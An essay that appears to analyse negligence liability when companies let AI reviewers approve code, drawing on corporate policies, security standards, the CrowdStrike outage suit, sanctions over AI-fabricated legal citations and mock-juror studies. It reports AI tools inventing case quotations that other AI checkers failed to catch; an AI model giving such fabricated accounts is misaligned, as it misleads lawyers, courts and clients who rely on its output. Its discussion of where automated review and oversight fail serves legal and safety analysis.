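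At the customer-service software company Intercom, an AI reviewer approves about 19 percent of changes on its own. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* says the reviewer does not accept large changes, and that the engineer who ships a change must watch it go live and remains accountable for it. At the software company Ona, the AI reviewer's approval is enough only for low-risk changes, according to Stark.

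Meta has done this on a much larger scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had reviewed 535,000 changes and merged 331,000 of them. An AI-written change has to come from an approved source and score low enough on a model that predicts incidents, and an AI reviewer has to judge every part of it safe. A change that shows any sign of a security flaw goes to a person. The system excludes code that affects financial reporting, among other categories. A person can still reject a change during a delay after approval.

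Changes that went through Meta's system caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But Meta selected those changes for being safe, so much of the difference is weak evidence of the quality of the review. Meta also lets its divisions set their own limits, and one has relaxed the risk threshold so far that the AI reviewer effectively decides alone which AI-written changes are too risky.

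Amazon is a less useful example of industry practice than early news coverage implied. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, said Amazon had begun a 90-day program requiring two reviews of changes to 335 critical systems. Other reports said junior engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and said in a published statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. A rule requiring two reviews of any critical change would be consistent with that denial, but an expert witness shouldn't cite Amazon as proof that large companies require senior approval of AI-written code.

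The companies with published rules let AI approve changes they consider low risk, and most say that people review the rest. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends much the same approach. It raises the question of what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it, and suggests that risky changes may also need separate security analysis, tests, and review by the team that owns the code. The retailer let its AI reviewer approve everything, including changes to customer data. The practice of companies like Vercel would therefore help the customer show that the retailer took more risk than its peers. The retailer could fairly reply that a few technology companies confident enough to publish their methods do not represent the whole industry.

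### Why a new practice is weaker evidence

A widespread practice is weak evidence of reasonable care if nobody yet knows whether it works. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the boom in AI review tools began in February 2026 and that companies' solutions still "feel more like experiments". People have usually had time to change a long-established custom in response to accidents. Companies that began letting AI approve changes this spring may not yet know which leaks they have let through.

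The practice also changes quickly, so an expert would have to show what companies were doing when the retailer merged the faulty change, not when the case reached trial. A good record with one model doesn't automatically carry over to its successor. Ona sensibly treats replacing the reviewer's model as a material change to its policy and requires the head of product design and engineering to approve it.

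Some habits are common only because they save time. Sonar found that 96 percent of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it. Gergely hears that some engineers now approve a change whenever the AI reviewer makes no substantive comments. If the retailer showed that half the industry does the same, that would mostly be evidence that many engineers approve code despite their own doubts about it.

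The pressure behind these habits is real. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* analyzed data from more than 500 organizations and found that engineers' output had risen 37 percent in a year, while their confidence that changes wouldn't break anything had fallen. At Meta, the average change by a human author had roughly doubled in size, and fewer changes were getting a review within a day. A court should consider the cost of clearing such a backlog, but the company gets the savings from faster review while its customers bear much of the harm from a leak.

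Customers can't easily correct this by shopping elsewhere, because they have no way of knowing how a retailer reviews its code. The barge owners in Hand's case had contracts with the tug company and could have asked whether its tugs carried radios, but Hand still did not decide the case by what tug owners usually did.

### Written standards

Courts generally treat written standards, a more formal kind of custom, as evidence too. The Missouri guide cites a case in which safety standards from the American National Standards Institute were relevant but not binding. Mandagere reports that in England, the taskforce considers industry guidance and expert evidence a "useful yardstick" for reasonable care.

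The Secure Software Development Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells organizations to decide whether a person should read the code, tools should analyze it, or both, and it allows fully automated analysis. A 2024 supplement on generative AI does not distinguish between human-written and AI-written code, because it assumes that all code will be evaluated for vulnerabilities before use. NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework asks organizations to define, assess and document how people oversee AI systems. None of these documents requires a human to approve every change. A retailer could cite them in support of AI review, but only if it had made the decision they call for and recorded its reasons.

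The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, is more specific about agents. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models warns against giving these applications too much autonomy and recommends that a human approve high-impact actions before they happen. Its later list for agents also warns that people may trust an agent too readily. An engineer who approves whatever the AI reviewer has passed would formally follow the first list's recommendation but make the mistake described in the second.

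Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) mainly concern how a company manages risk. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, requires a procedure for controlling changes to systems, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires a management system for AI. Neither requires a human to review each change. Vercel says compliance frameworks require a consistent, auditable process, not manual review. Before expanding its system, Intercom checked with its auditors that its records would meet ISO standards and SOC 2, a common type of security audit.

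Intercom was prudent to consult the auditors early, and the records would help it explain its decisions to a court. But an auditor checks whether a company meets the standard's requirements, not whether it should have let an AI reviewer approve a particular kind of change. Companies can also hold certificates without meeting the standard in practice. The claimant could cite advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies that a person should approve high-stakes actions. That advice doesn't bind a private retailer, but courts can treat government recommendations as evidence of reasonable care, just as they can private standards.

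### State safe harbors

Several American states give written standards more force through safe harbor laws, which protect a defendant who followed a stated standard. These laws cover a company's whole security program, and none of those described here treats an AI reviewer's approval as enough.

Since 2018, Ohio's Data Protection Act has given companies a defense to tort claims, such as negligence, that blame a data breach on their failure to have reasonable security controls. To use the defense, a company must prove that it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 series. The program should suit the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. The act gives no defense to breach of contract claims.

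Even if the retailer could prove all of that, the safe harbor might not apply to the customer's negligence claim. Ohio's definition of a data breach requires a material risk of identity theft or other fraud, and a leak of names, addresses and purchases may not create one. But without that risk, the customer would also find it harder to prove a loss.

If the law did apply, the AI reviewer would be only one part of the program. NIST's framework also covers areas such as data access, attack detection, and recovery. It includes using secure development practices and monitoring how well they perform, so a retailer that had never measured its reviewer's miss rate would have an obvious gap. The retailer would also have to comply with its own program, which could be an even bigger problem. Many security policies, especially older ones, require a second engineer to approve each change. A company that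 switched to an AI reviewer without revising such a policy would have broken its own rule.

Texas gives businesses less protection. Since September 2025, a business with fewer than 250 employees that maintains a suitable cybersecurity program does not have to pay exemplary damages, which punish a defendant, over a breach of sensitive personal information. Businesses with fewer than 20 employees need simple measures such as password rules and staff training, while those with 100 or more must follow a full cybersecurity framework. A small Texas retailer could therefore qualify without any code review, but it would still have to compensate people for their losses if a jury found it negligent.

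Texas has another safe harbor in its AI governance act, in force since January 2026. It can help a company that discovers its own violation through testing or internal review and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's AI framework or a similar one. But it applies only when the state attorney general enforces that act, so it would not protect the retailer in a customer's lawsuit.

Utah's law resembles Ohio's, and Connecticut's limits punitive damages. Tennessee shields private companies from class actions over cybersecurity events unless they were at least grossly negligent. It doesn't require them to follow any framework. Under that law, customers harmed by a company's careless reliance on an AI reviewer might have no remedy if each lost too little to justify suing alone.

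### When is it negligent not to use an AI reviewer?

The tug owners in Hand's case lost because their boats lacked a new device, and a company that refuses to use an AI reviewer could face the same argument. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts this argument for professionals. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes the taskforce's test, which is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used AI in that context. The answer depends on professional guidance and on expert evidence about what competent colleagues do. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), one of the taskforce's examples of possible negligence is failing to adopt AI tools that have become standard practice.

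In the taskforce's quite cautious example, a solicitor's mistake is failing to advise a client that it may wish to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing a large volume of documents. English courts have allowed software to help sort documents in litigation since 2016, so lawyers have had plenty of time to learn about it. An AI reviewer that became useful only this year is a harder case.

DAC Beachcroft questions how such a standard would develop when adoption, resources and support differ so much across the profession. A small firm may be unable to afford the tools a large one uses, or to check their output properly. In Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert*, Caroline Hearn suggests that professionals could face claims both for failing to use AI to review documents and for using it badly. That could push cautious firms into buying tools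 they don't understand.

*Bolam* should reduce that pressure in England. A professional who works without AI is not negligent as long as a responsible body of professionals still does the same for logical reasons. A duty to use AI would therefore arise only once hardly any competent colleague worked without it. An ordinary American business could face one much earlier, because Hand was willing to require a radio that only one towing company supplied.

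Suppose a rival retailer has engineers read all of its 10,000 yearly changes but uses no AI reviewer. On the invented figures used earlier, ten changes are dangerous, each would cause $500,000 of harm, and the engineers catch half, which leaves $2.5 million of expected harm. An AI reviewer costing $50,000 that caught only a fifth of the dangerous changes they missed would prevent $500,000 of that harm, so the rival would need a good reason to refuse it. Assuming a fifth is not especially generous, given how many overlooked flaws the best models found in SecPRBench.

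The rival may have a good reason not to use an AI reviewer. It may already have automated tests that catch the same mistakes, be unwilling to send secret source code to a vendor, or be too small for the price to make sense. In early 2025 it could also have said that the tools didn't work, and the test of GitHub's early reviewer would have supported that claim, but this excuse is much weaker now. The argument for a duty is strongest when an AI reviewer is added to human review, as a radio adds to what a crew can see, and it doesn't support a company that replaced its engineers with an AI reviewer.

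A customer of the rival would still have to prove that an AI reviewer would have prevented her loss. An average detection rate would be weak evidence, since even the best model in Airbnb's test found only about half of the flaws. Her lawyers would do better to take a reviewer that was commercially available at the time and run it on the actual change several times, because its verdict may vary.

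## How have courts treated people who relied on an automated check?

Courts have given little direct guidance on AI reviewers. In May 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that no federal court had addressed a data breach through AI-written software, and in August Judge Smith found hardly any caselaw on responsibility for AI agents. Lawyers for the retailer and its customer would therefore have to argue from related cases. The most useful are a lawsuit over a software update that an automated check wrongly passed, and sanctions against lawyers who relied on AI for their citations. Experiments with mock jurors also give some idea of how ordinary people judge a professional who used AI.

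### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that watches computers for signs of an attack. On July 19, 2024, the company sent out an update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled 7,000 flights and claims to have lost more than $500 million, according to the aviation news service ch-aviation.

The update contained new patterns for recognizing attacks, which CrowdStrike checked before release with a program called the Content Validator. The validator applied fixed rules, so it was closer to an ordinary automated test than to an AI reviewer. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the validator passed the update because it compared the new patterns with a definitions file. That file stated that patterns of this type could test 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but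 the software on customers' computers supplied only 20.

The mismatch had existed since February without causing trouble because every earlier pattern accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. One of the July patterns required a specific value there. Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and the whole computer crashed because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows.

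CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases and its stress test also had the same blind spot, since they all accepted anything in the 21st position. This resembles the correlated errors of AI reviewers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company released the July patterns based on testing it had done in March. The validator's standard of correctness also came from the file that contained the mistake. An AI reviewer could fail the same way if a coding agent writes both a change and the description of what the change should do, and the reviewer only checks that the two agree.

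Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. According to the judge's summary, quoted by Stempel for Reuters, Delta's main allegation is that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update "on one computer before its deployment". According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the update also lacked a staged release, in which a company sends an update to a few computers and watches for problems before sending it to more. After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases, began testing every new pattern, and let customers decide when to receive updates.

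Delta may not be able to make much use of those improvements as evidence. American courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by pointing to what the defendant fixed afterwards, because that would discourage companies from fixing things. Delta may still be able to use the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that staged release was feasible if CrowdStrike denied it.

Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care. Ordinary negligence would be easier to prove, but Delta's contract limits what CrowdStrike must pay. Delta presumably chose the harder claim because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence.

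On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta's claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass proceed. News coverage differs on how well Delta did. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge threw out the most serious allegations, including fraud and product liability.

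Ellerbe did not find that CrowdStrike had been careless. At this stage a judge assumes the claimant's account of the facts is true, and legal experts cited by Transportation Today say a Georgia court can't dismiss a complaint unless it is certain that no claim could succeed. The ruling therefore modestly supports the retailer's customer. It suggests that a defendant can't end a case early just because an automated check passed the faulty product.

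CrowdStrike's public response has focused more on damages than on testing. Its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, told The Register that he expects the court to reject Delta's claims or cap them in the "single-digit millions", Jones reported. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have also criticized Delta for how it handled the outage and for refusing their help, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If that criticism is fair, it may reduce what Delta can recover, but it doesn't affect whether CrowdStrike should have tried the update on a computer first.

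The case was still unresolved in March 2026, when CrowdStrike filed its annual report. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in that report, describes discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other, as "ongoing". It also puts the cost of the outage and related matters at about $178 million over two financial years, after insurance. None of the court rulings described in the note had decided whether CrowdStrike took reasonable care.

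Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, also sued it for ordinary negligence. Their position was closer to that of someone suing a review vendor she has never dealt with. But a federal court dismissed the case in June 2025 because the federal airline deregulation law overrides state-law claims about airline services (CrowdStrike, 2025). The passengers' appeal was pending in March 2026.

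CrowdStrike's crash was an outage, and no stranger read anyone's data. Still, like CrowdStrike, the retailer released a faulty change after an automated check had passed it. Each could have caught the fault with a simple test. CrowdStrike could have tried the update on one computer, and the retailer could have tried to open another customer's order.

The retailer is worse off than CrowdStrike in one respect, because vendors of AI reviewers warn that their products miss things, whereas CrowdStrike apparently didn't know that its validator had a bug. But the retailer could argue that its fault was harder to notice. The July update crashed computers almost at once, so nearly any trial run would have exposed it. A page with a missing ownership check works normally for customers who look at their own orders. A staged release would have limited how many people the leak affected, but it might not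 have revealed the leak.

### Lawyers who let AI check AI

*Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in September 2025, involved a lawyer who used AI to review AI-edited briefs. Amir Mostafavi was appealing a ruling against his client in an employment dispute. He drafted the briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI tools to look for errors. He then filed the enhanced versions without reading them. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated.

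The court saw nothing inherently wrong with a lawyer using AI. But it held that lawyers have a fundamental duty to read the cases they cite, and adopted another court's statement that they "cannot delegate that role to AI" or any other technology. It also said AI is no different in this respect from a law clerk or an intern, whose citations a competent lawyer would check just as carefully.

Mostafavi said he hadn't known that AI invents cases. The judges believed him but pointed out that courts and the press had been discussing the problem for several years. They also rejected his argument that the errors were isolated. They ordered him to pay the court $10,000 and give his client a copy of the opinion, and they sent another copy to the State Bar. They called the amount conservative because he had shown remorse and hadn't meant to deceive anyone. The court awarded his opponent ordinary appeal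 costs but no sanctions, partly because the opponent's lawyers hadn't reported the fabrications and seemed not to have noticed them.

In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon, the managing attorney of the appellate district that decided the case, names the other tools as Claude, Gemini and Grok and concludes that "AI cannot verify AI". That phrase is his own, not the court's, and it is too broad, since measured miss rates show that AI reviewers catch many faults even though they miss many others. The opinion doesn't record what Mostafavi asked the tools to look for, or whether they could look up cases. A simple program that searched a legal database for each quotation would probably have exposed all 21 fabrications.

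More reliable tools would not have excused the lawyer in *Noland*, though, because the court requires lawyers to personally read the cases they cite. Another district of the California Court of Appeal soon cited *Noland* in *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025), when it ordered a lawyer to explain why it should not sanction him for relying on fabricated authority.

### The English rule in *Ayinde*

English judges have taken a similar view. A barrister for a man seeking temporary housing cited five cases that did not exist, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). The man's solicitors dismissed the problem as "minor citation errors". Mr Justice Ritchie, the first judge in the case, could not determine whether AI had invented the cases, but he still referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, meaning legal costs their conduct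 had caused.

In June 2025 two more senior judges considered the matter together with a second case. Their High Court ruling, *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), requires lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. Asking a second chatbot to confirm the first one's citations would presumably not be enough, because a chatbot is not an authoritative source.

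The court decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers who had cited fictitious cases, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). A lawyer who puts false material before a court is in contempt only if they know it is false or don't honestly believe it is true. Negligence is not enough for contempt, but it can justify a wasted costs order, so that sanction is the closest to the retailer's situation.

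The judges also said that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms should take practical measures to ensure that everyone understands their duties when using AI, and warned that courts will ask about those measures in future cases. This part of the decision also applies well to companies. If the retailer's engineers had approved whatever the AI reviewer passed, the customer's lawyer would want to know what managers had told them to check.

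The Denver Gazette's *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations* reports that on February 9, 2026, a U.S. appeals court ordered Kusmin Linda Amarsingh to pay the opposing side $1,000. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that ChatGPT had supplied seven fabricated citations. The court let her appeal continue, but Judge Harris Hartz called her failings "quite serious". The coverage mentions no second AI tool, so the case is about trusting AI output without a check, which is easier to condemn than trusting an AI reviewer.

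### Why a lawyer's duty is stricter than the retailer's

A lawyer owes a personal duty to the court, and the court can punish a breach even if nobody suffered a loss. Negligence law lets a company leave checking to a tool if that is reasonable, and it compensates only people who can prove a loss. If the customer's lawyer cited *Noland* as the standard for software engineers, the retailer's lawyer could fairly object that the case sets a stricter rule for a different job.

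Mostafavi would probably have been careless by ordinary standards too. Looking up 23 quotations might take a few hours, while a brief full of invented law can lose a client the case. Under the Hand formula, checking the quotations is a small burden compared with a large and foreseeable loss. The retailer has a much better argument about cost, except for the 500 changes a year that touch customer data.

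The court's answer to Mostafavi's claim of ignorance also applies to people who rely on AI reviewers in security. Unlike the duty to read every case, that answer depends on what was widely known at the time, as foreseeability does in a negligence case.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

Verdicts on professionals who relied on AI are hard to study because most malpractice cases settle and the rest take years. Researchers have instead asked members of the public to decide hypothetical cases.

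Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher there. More than 1,300 people considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The results for the brain bleed were:

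| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned an error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

An AI that agreed with the radiologist helped the defense only a little when participants knew nothing about its error rate, while one that had correctly disagreed hurt the defense badly. This suggests that a jury could judge a company more harshly for overriding an AI reviewer's warning than for never having had a reviewer. OpenAI's responders, for example, knew in June about a monitoring tool's alert and let the hacking test continue. Jurors might well be less forgiving of that than of an attack that no tool had detected.

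This would be a bad reason not to use a reviewer. The people in the experiment judged cases in which the harm had already happened, and a good reviewer prevents some of those cases.

Bernstein and his colleagues then tested whether the order of the work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Some read that the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 74.7 percent of them sided with the patient. The share was 52.9 percent among those who read that the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the result.

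So an engineer who reads a change before seeing the AI reviewer's verdict may be easier to defend than one who reads it afterwards. But the second look took extra time and didn't help this patient, because the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion twice. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests. Engineers who feared lawsuits could similarly start changing sound code whenever an AI reviewer raised a false alarm.

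The most important difference for the retailer is that a trained doctor looked at the scan in every version of the experiments, whereas nobody at the retailer looked at the change. It would be risky to assume that jurors would be as lenient with a company that relied on an AI reviewer alone as with a doctor whose AI agreed. According to AJMC (2026), a medical news site, the researchers also told participants in the follow-up study that radiologists owe their patients a duty of care. The retailer's customer may have to establish that the retailer owed one.

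### Does following AI advice protect a defendant?

In an earlier experiment on AI that gives advice, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*) asked a representative sample of Americans about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The researchers analyzed answers from 1,356 of the 2,060 people who finished, excluding most of the others for failing comprehension questions. They report that including everyone does not change the findings.

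Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and analyzed answers from 1,202 Americans. The table shows the Americans' average ratings, with higher numbers better for the doctor.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 |
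| Unusual dose | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Doctors did best when they gave the standard dose and the AI had recommended it, and worst when they departed from standard care against the AI's advice. In 2020, doctors who followed an unusual AI recommendation did slightly better than those who rejected it. By 2023, there was no clear difference.

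The gap between the highest and lowest ratings also shrank, from 1.9 points to 0.7. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in some other way. Either way, a company should be careful about relying on the larger effect from 2020. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed German laypeople and 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Both groups rated a doctor more highly for following standard advice than for rejecting it.

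Most companies that have published their rules for AI approval send changes like the orders page to a person, so the retailer looks more like a doctor who followed unusual advice than the doctor in the top row, who did the usual thing with the AI's approval. The doctor who followed unusual advice still did reasonably well in the experiment, but that doctor considered each recommendation before acting on it, while the retailer had agreed in advance to accept every approval. Doctors also benefit from a deference to professional custom that American software engineers probably can't claim.

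Participants in all these experiments answered a survey about a short story, without hearing expert witnesses or having to argue with other jurors. A result near 50 percent doesn't mean the patient would win half of such trials, because a real jury usually has to reach a unanimous or nearly unanimous verdict. The differences between versions of a story are better evidence than the percentages themselves.

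### Which error rate would the jury hear?

In Bernstein's first experiment, telling participants the AI's false omission rate helped the defense most. When the AI had also missed the bleed, this information cut support for the patient from half to a third. The false omission rate is the share of scans cleared by the AI that show a problem. It is easy to confuse with the miss rate, the share of scans with a problem that the AI clears.

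The two numbers can differ greatly. In the retailer's invented example, ten of 10,000 yearly changes are dangerous and the AI reviewer lets two of them through, so its miss rate is 20 percent. If it blocks no harmless changes, it approves 9,992 changes, of which the two dangerous ones make up 0.02 percent. The retailer's lawyer could tell the jury that about one in 5,000 of the reviewer's approvals is wrong, while the customer's lawyer could say that it misses one dangerous change in five. Both statements are true, but jurors who hear only one will probably get the wrong impression of how safe the retailer's arrangement was.

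It is also unclear why the statistic helped. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and sympathize more with radiologists who contradict it once they learn about its errors. That could explain sympathy for a radiologist who overruled the AI, but this one had agreed with it. Participants may instead have concluded that the bleed was hard to see, or that it was reasonable to trust an AI with so few bad approvals. The last explanation would help the retailer most. If participants were only reacting to a reminder that AI makes mistakes, the same evidence could hurt a company that had let an AI reviewer decide alone.

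## When is a security check only for show?

So far, the retailer could at worst be accused of trusting its AI reviewer too much. A customer's lawyer might go further and argue that nobody at the company expected the reviewer to catch anything, and that the company used it only to be able to say it had one.

An AI reviewer kept only for show would be security theater, a measure that gives the appearance of security with little or none of the substance. The security technologist Bruce Schneier introduced the term in *Beyond Fear* (2003). Popik's *Security Theater* quotes the original passage, which describes countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality". In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), Schneier argued that the best defenses against terrorism, such as investigation and intelligence, are largely invisible, and that politicians are far more likely to choose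 theater.

Some defend security theater because it reassures the public, but that defense doesn't carry over to AI code review. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* argues that without airport checkpoints many people would not have flown at all, however few hijackers the checkpoints stopped. Schneier came to accept part of this argument. In a talk described in Linux Pro Magazine's *USENIX LISA*, he said that people can feel safe without being safe and vice versa, and he gave the safety cap on a bottle as an example of theater. Shoppers, however, never see the retailer's AI reviewer, so it reassures only the engineers and managers who might otherwise have taken another precaution.

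### The 2015 airport tests

Investigators from the Department of Homeland Security posed as passengers and tried to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints at American airports. They succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, according to Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*. Officials confirmed the result to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. The miss rate was 96 percent, and even allowing for chance in so small a sample, the true rate for such testers was probably above 88 percent.

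Schneier (2015) reported in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* that the department moved the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to another job. The department's inspector general, John Roth, told a Senate subcommittee about covert tests at eight airports. He blamed technology, procedures and human error, and said his team had "found layers of security simply missing", according to 50SKYSHADES.

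Despite this result, screeners regularly find guns that passengers forgot they had packed. The testers were trying to get through, and a check that is decent at catching careless mistakes can still be useless against someone trying to beat it. An AI reviewer therefore needs separate tests for accidental flaws and for hostile code. The retailer's missing ownership check was an accident, so a reviewer's record against hostile code would be weak evidence of whether it should have caught that mistake.

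The tests also don't show that anyone in charge knew how weak the checkpoints were before the results came in, which matters a good deal in law.

### Failed, weak or empty?

People use "theater" for three situations that a court would treat very differently:

- A sound check that failed once. The reviewer catches nearly every missing ownership check in realistic tests, but it missed this one.
- A weak check that its owner believed in. The reviewer misses most of them, and the retailer never found out.
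- An empty check. The reviewer misses most of them, and the retailer knew this and carried on as before.

The leak looks the same whether the check was sound, weak or empty. Measuring the miss rate distinguishes a sound check from a weak one, but only evidence about what people knew distinguishes a weak check from an empty one, which is the only kind that is fully for show. A customer has little to sue over if the check was sound and the retailer had no other precaution worth its cost. If the check was weak, the case is an ordinary negligence dispute about what a reasonable company would have found out.

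The vendor and the deployer may also know different things about the same product. A vendor can sell a check it knows does nothing to a deployer who believes it works.

### Evolv and the AI weapons scanner

Evolv makes a walk-through scanner for the entrances of schools, hospitals and stadiums. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). The BBC reported that Evolv claimed its AI scanner could detect all weapons. Evolv also advertised that the scanner would ignore harmless things like laptops and water bottles, be more accurate than a metal detector and cut staffing costs by 70 percent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*.

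The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Evolv's scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife then used in a school stabbing, and had often raised the alarm over harmless items. The BBC had already investigated and disputed Evolv's claims. StateScoop dates the FTC's investigation to October 2023.

The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 to bring the case against Evolv, which settled in November 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. According to the FTC, it also bans unsupported claims about the scanner's accuracy, speed, labor costs, test results and use of AI.

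Evolv's scanner was a real detector, and the settlement doesn't establish that the company knew its claims were wrong. The FTC didn't need to prove that. Inside Global Tech quotes the complaint's charge of "false or unsupported claims", and a claim is unsupported if the company lacks good evidence for it, even if it believes the claim. For the schools, however, belief is harder to claim since the news coverage. A school could say before then that it had believed in the scanner, but one that now relied on the scanner alone to find knives would have trouble saying so.

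A closer match for an AI reviewer is Workado's tool for detecting AI-written text, which the company advertised as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing on general writing had found 53 percent accuracy, about the same as a coin toss. The model had been trained mainly on academic writing. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims it could not support. Neither company sold code review, but a code review vendor would invite the same complaint if it advertised a miss rate measured on flaws that were easy to find.

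### Trustwave's clean reports

The security company Trustwave checked whether Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor, met the card industry's data security standard. Trustwave ran automated scans for weaknesses, assessed Heartland yearly, and issued a compliance report in April 2008. By that October, thieves had stolen more than 88 million card numbers from Heartland. Visa later found eight violations of the standard despite Trustwave's clean reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trustwave Sued by Insurers Following Heartland Breach*.

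According to the Delaware Superior Court (2024), a hacker planted malware in December 2007 through an input field in Payroll Manager, an application on Heartland's office network. Trustwave's scans that August and September had left out Payroll Manager because the office network should have had no connection to the payment network, which handled card data. Investigators later found at least three connections between the two. Heartland noticed the attack within two days and tried to contain it, but some of the malware survived and had reached the payment network by May 2008.

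Heartland's insurers had paid out $30 million and wanted Trustwave to reimburse them. Trustwave replied that the industry's rules made Heartland responsible for deciding what the scans covered, and that a scan might have missed the flaw anyway. An internal Trustwave email suggested that Heartland had described the December attack as only a vulnerability it had found itself. The assessment also measured compliance with a standard, not security. The insurers' own expert agreed on this point, testifying that "security is not a thing you can validate". But the insurers pointed out that worksheets attached to Trustwave's report mentioned a connection into the payment network, which should have made the assessor look further.

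The contract said that Trustwave's services did not guarantee security, and it capped Trustwave's liability at the fees Heartland had paid, which the insurers put at $80,000. The judge thought such a cap was enforceable if it applied, since a security company does not automatically become its client's insurer. He did not accept that the "no guarantee" clause excused careless work, because Trustwave had also promised to do the job professionally. In March 2024 he refused to decide the case for either side without a trial. The court had dismissed the insurers' gross negligence claims in 2019 because they came too late, so it never considered whether Trustwave had been grossly negligent.

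Other suits against Trustwave have established little about the quality of its work. According to eWeek's *Banks Drop Lawsuit Against Target, Trustwave*, banks sued Trustwave after the 2013 breach at the retailer Target but dropped the case, and Trustwave's chief executive said the company had never monitored Target's network. After a breach at the card processor Euronet, a Delaware court dismissed some warranty claims against Trustwave and let others proceed, JD Supra reported.

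Heartland's insurers may have had a good argument that the assessment was weak, but no court has found that it was only for show. The case is most useful as a warning that a clean scan is evidence only about the systems it covered. An AI reviewer that is given the edited lines of an orders page, but not the code that decides who may open an order, can truthfully report that it found no problems without having checked whether the wrong people can open orders.

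### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a $300 million business built by two former MIT students, sold software that helps companies pass security audits, mainly SOC 2. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, preparing for an audit normally takes six to twelve months, but Delve promised to do it in days with AI agents.

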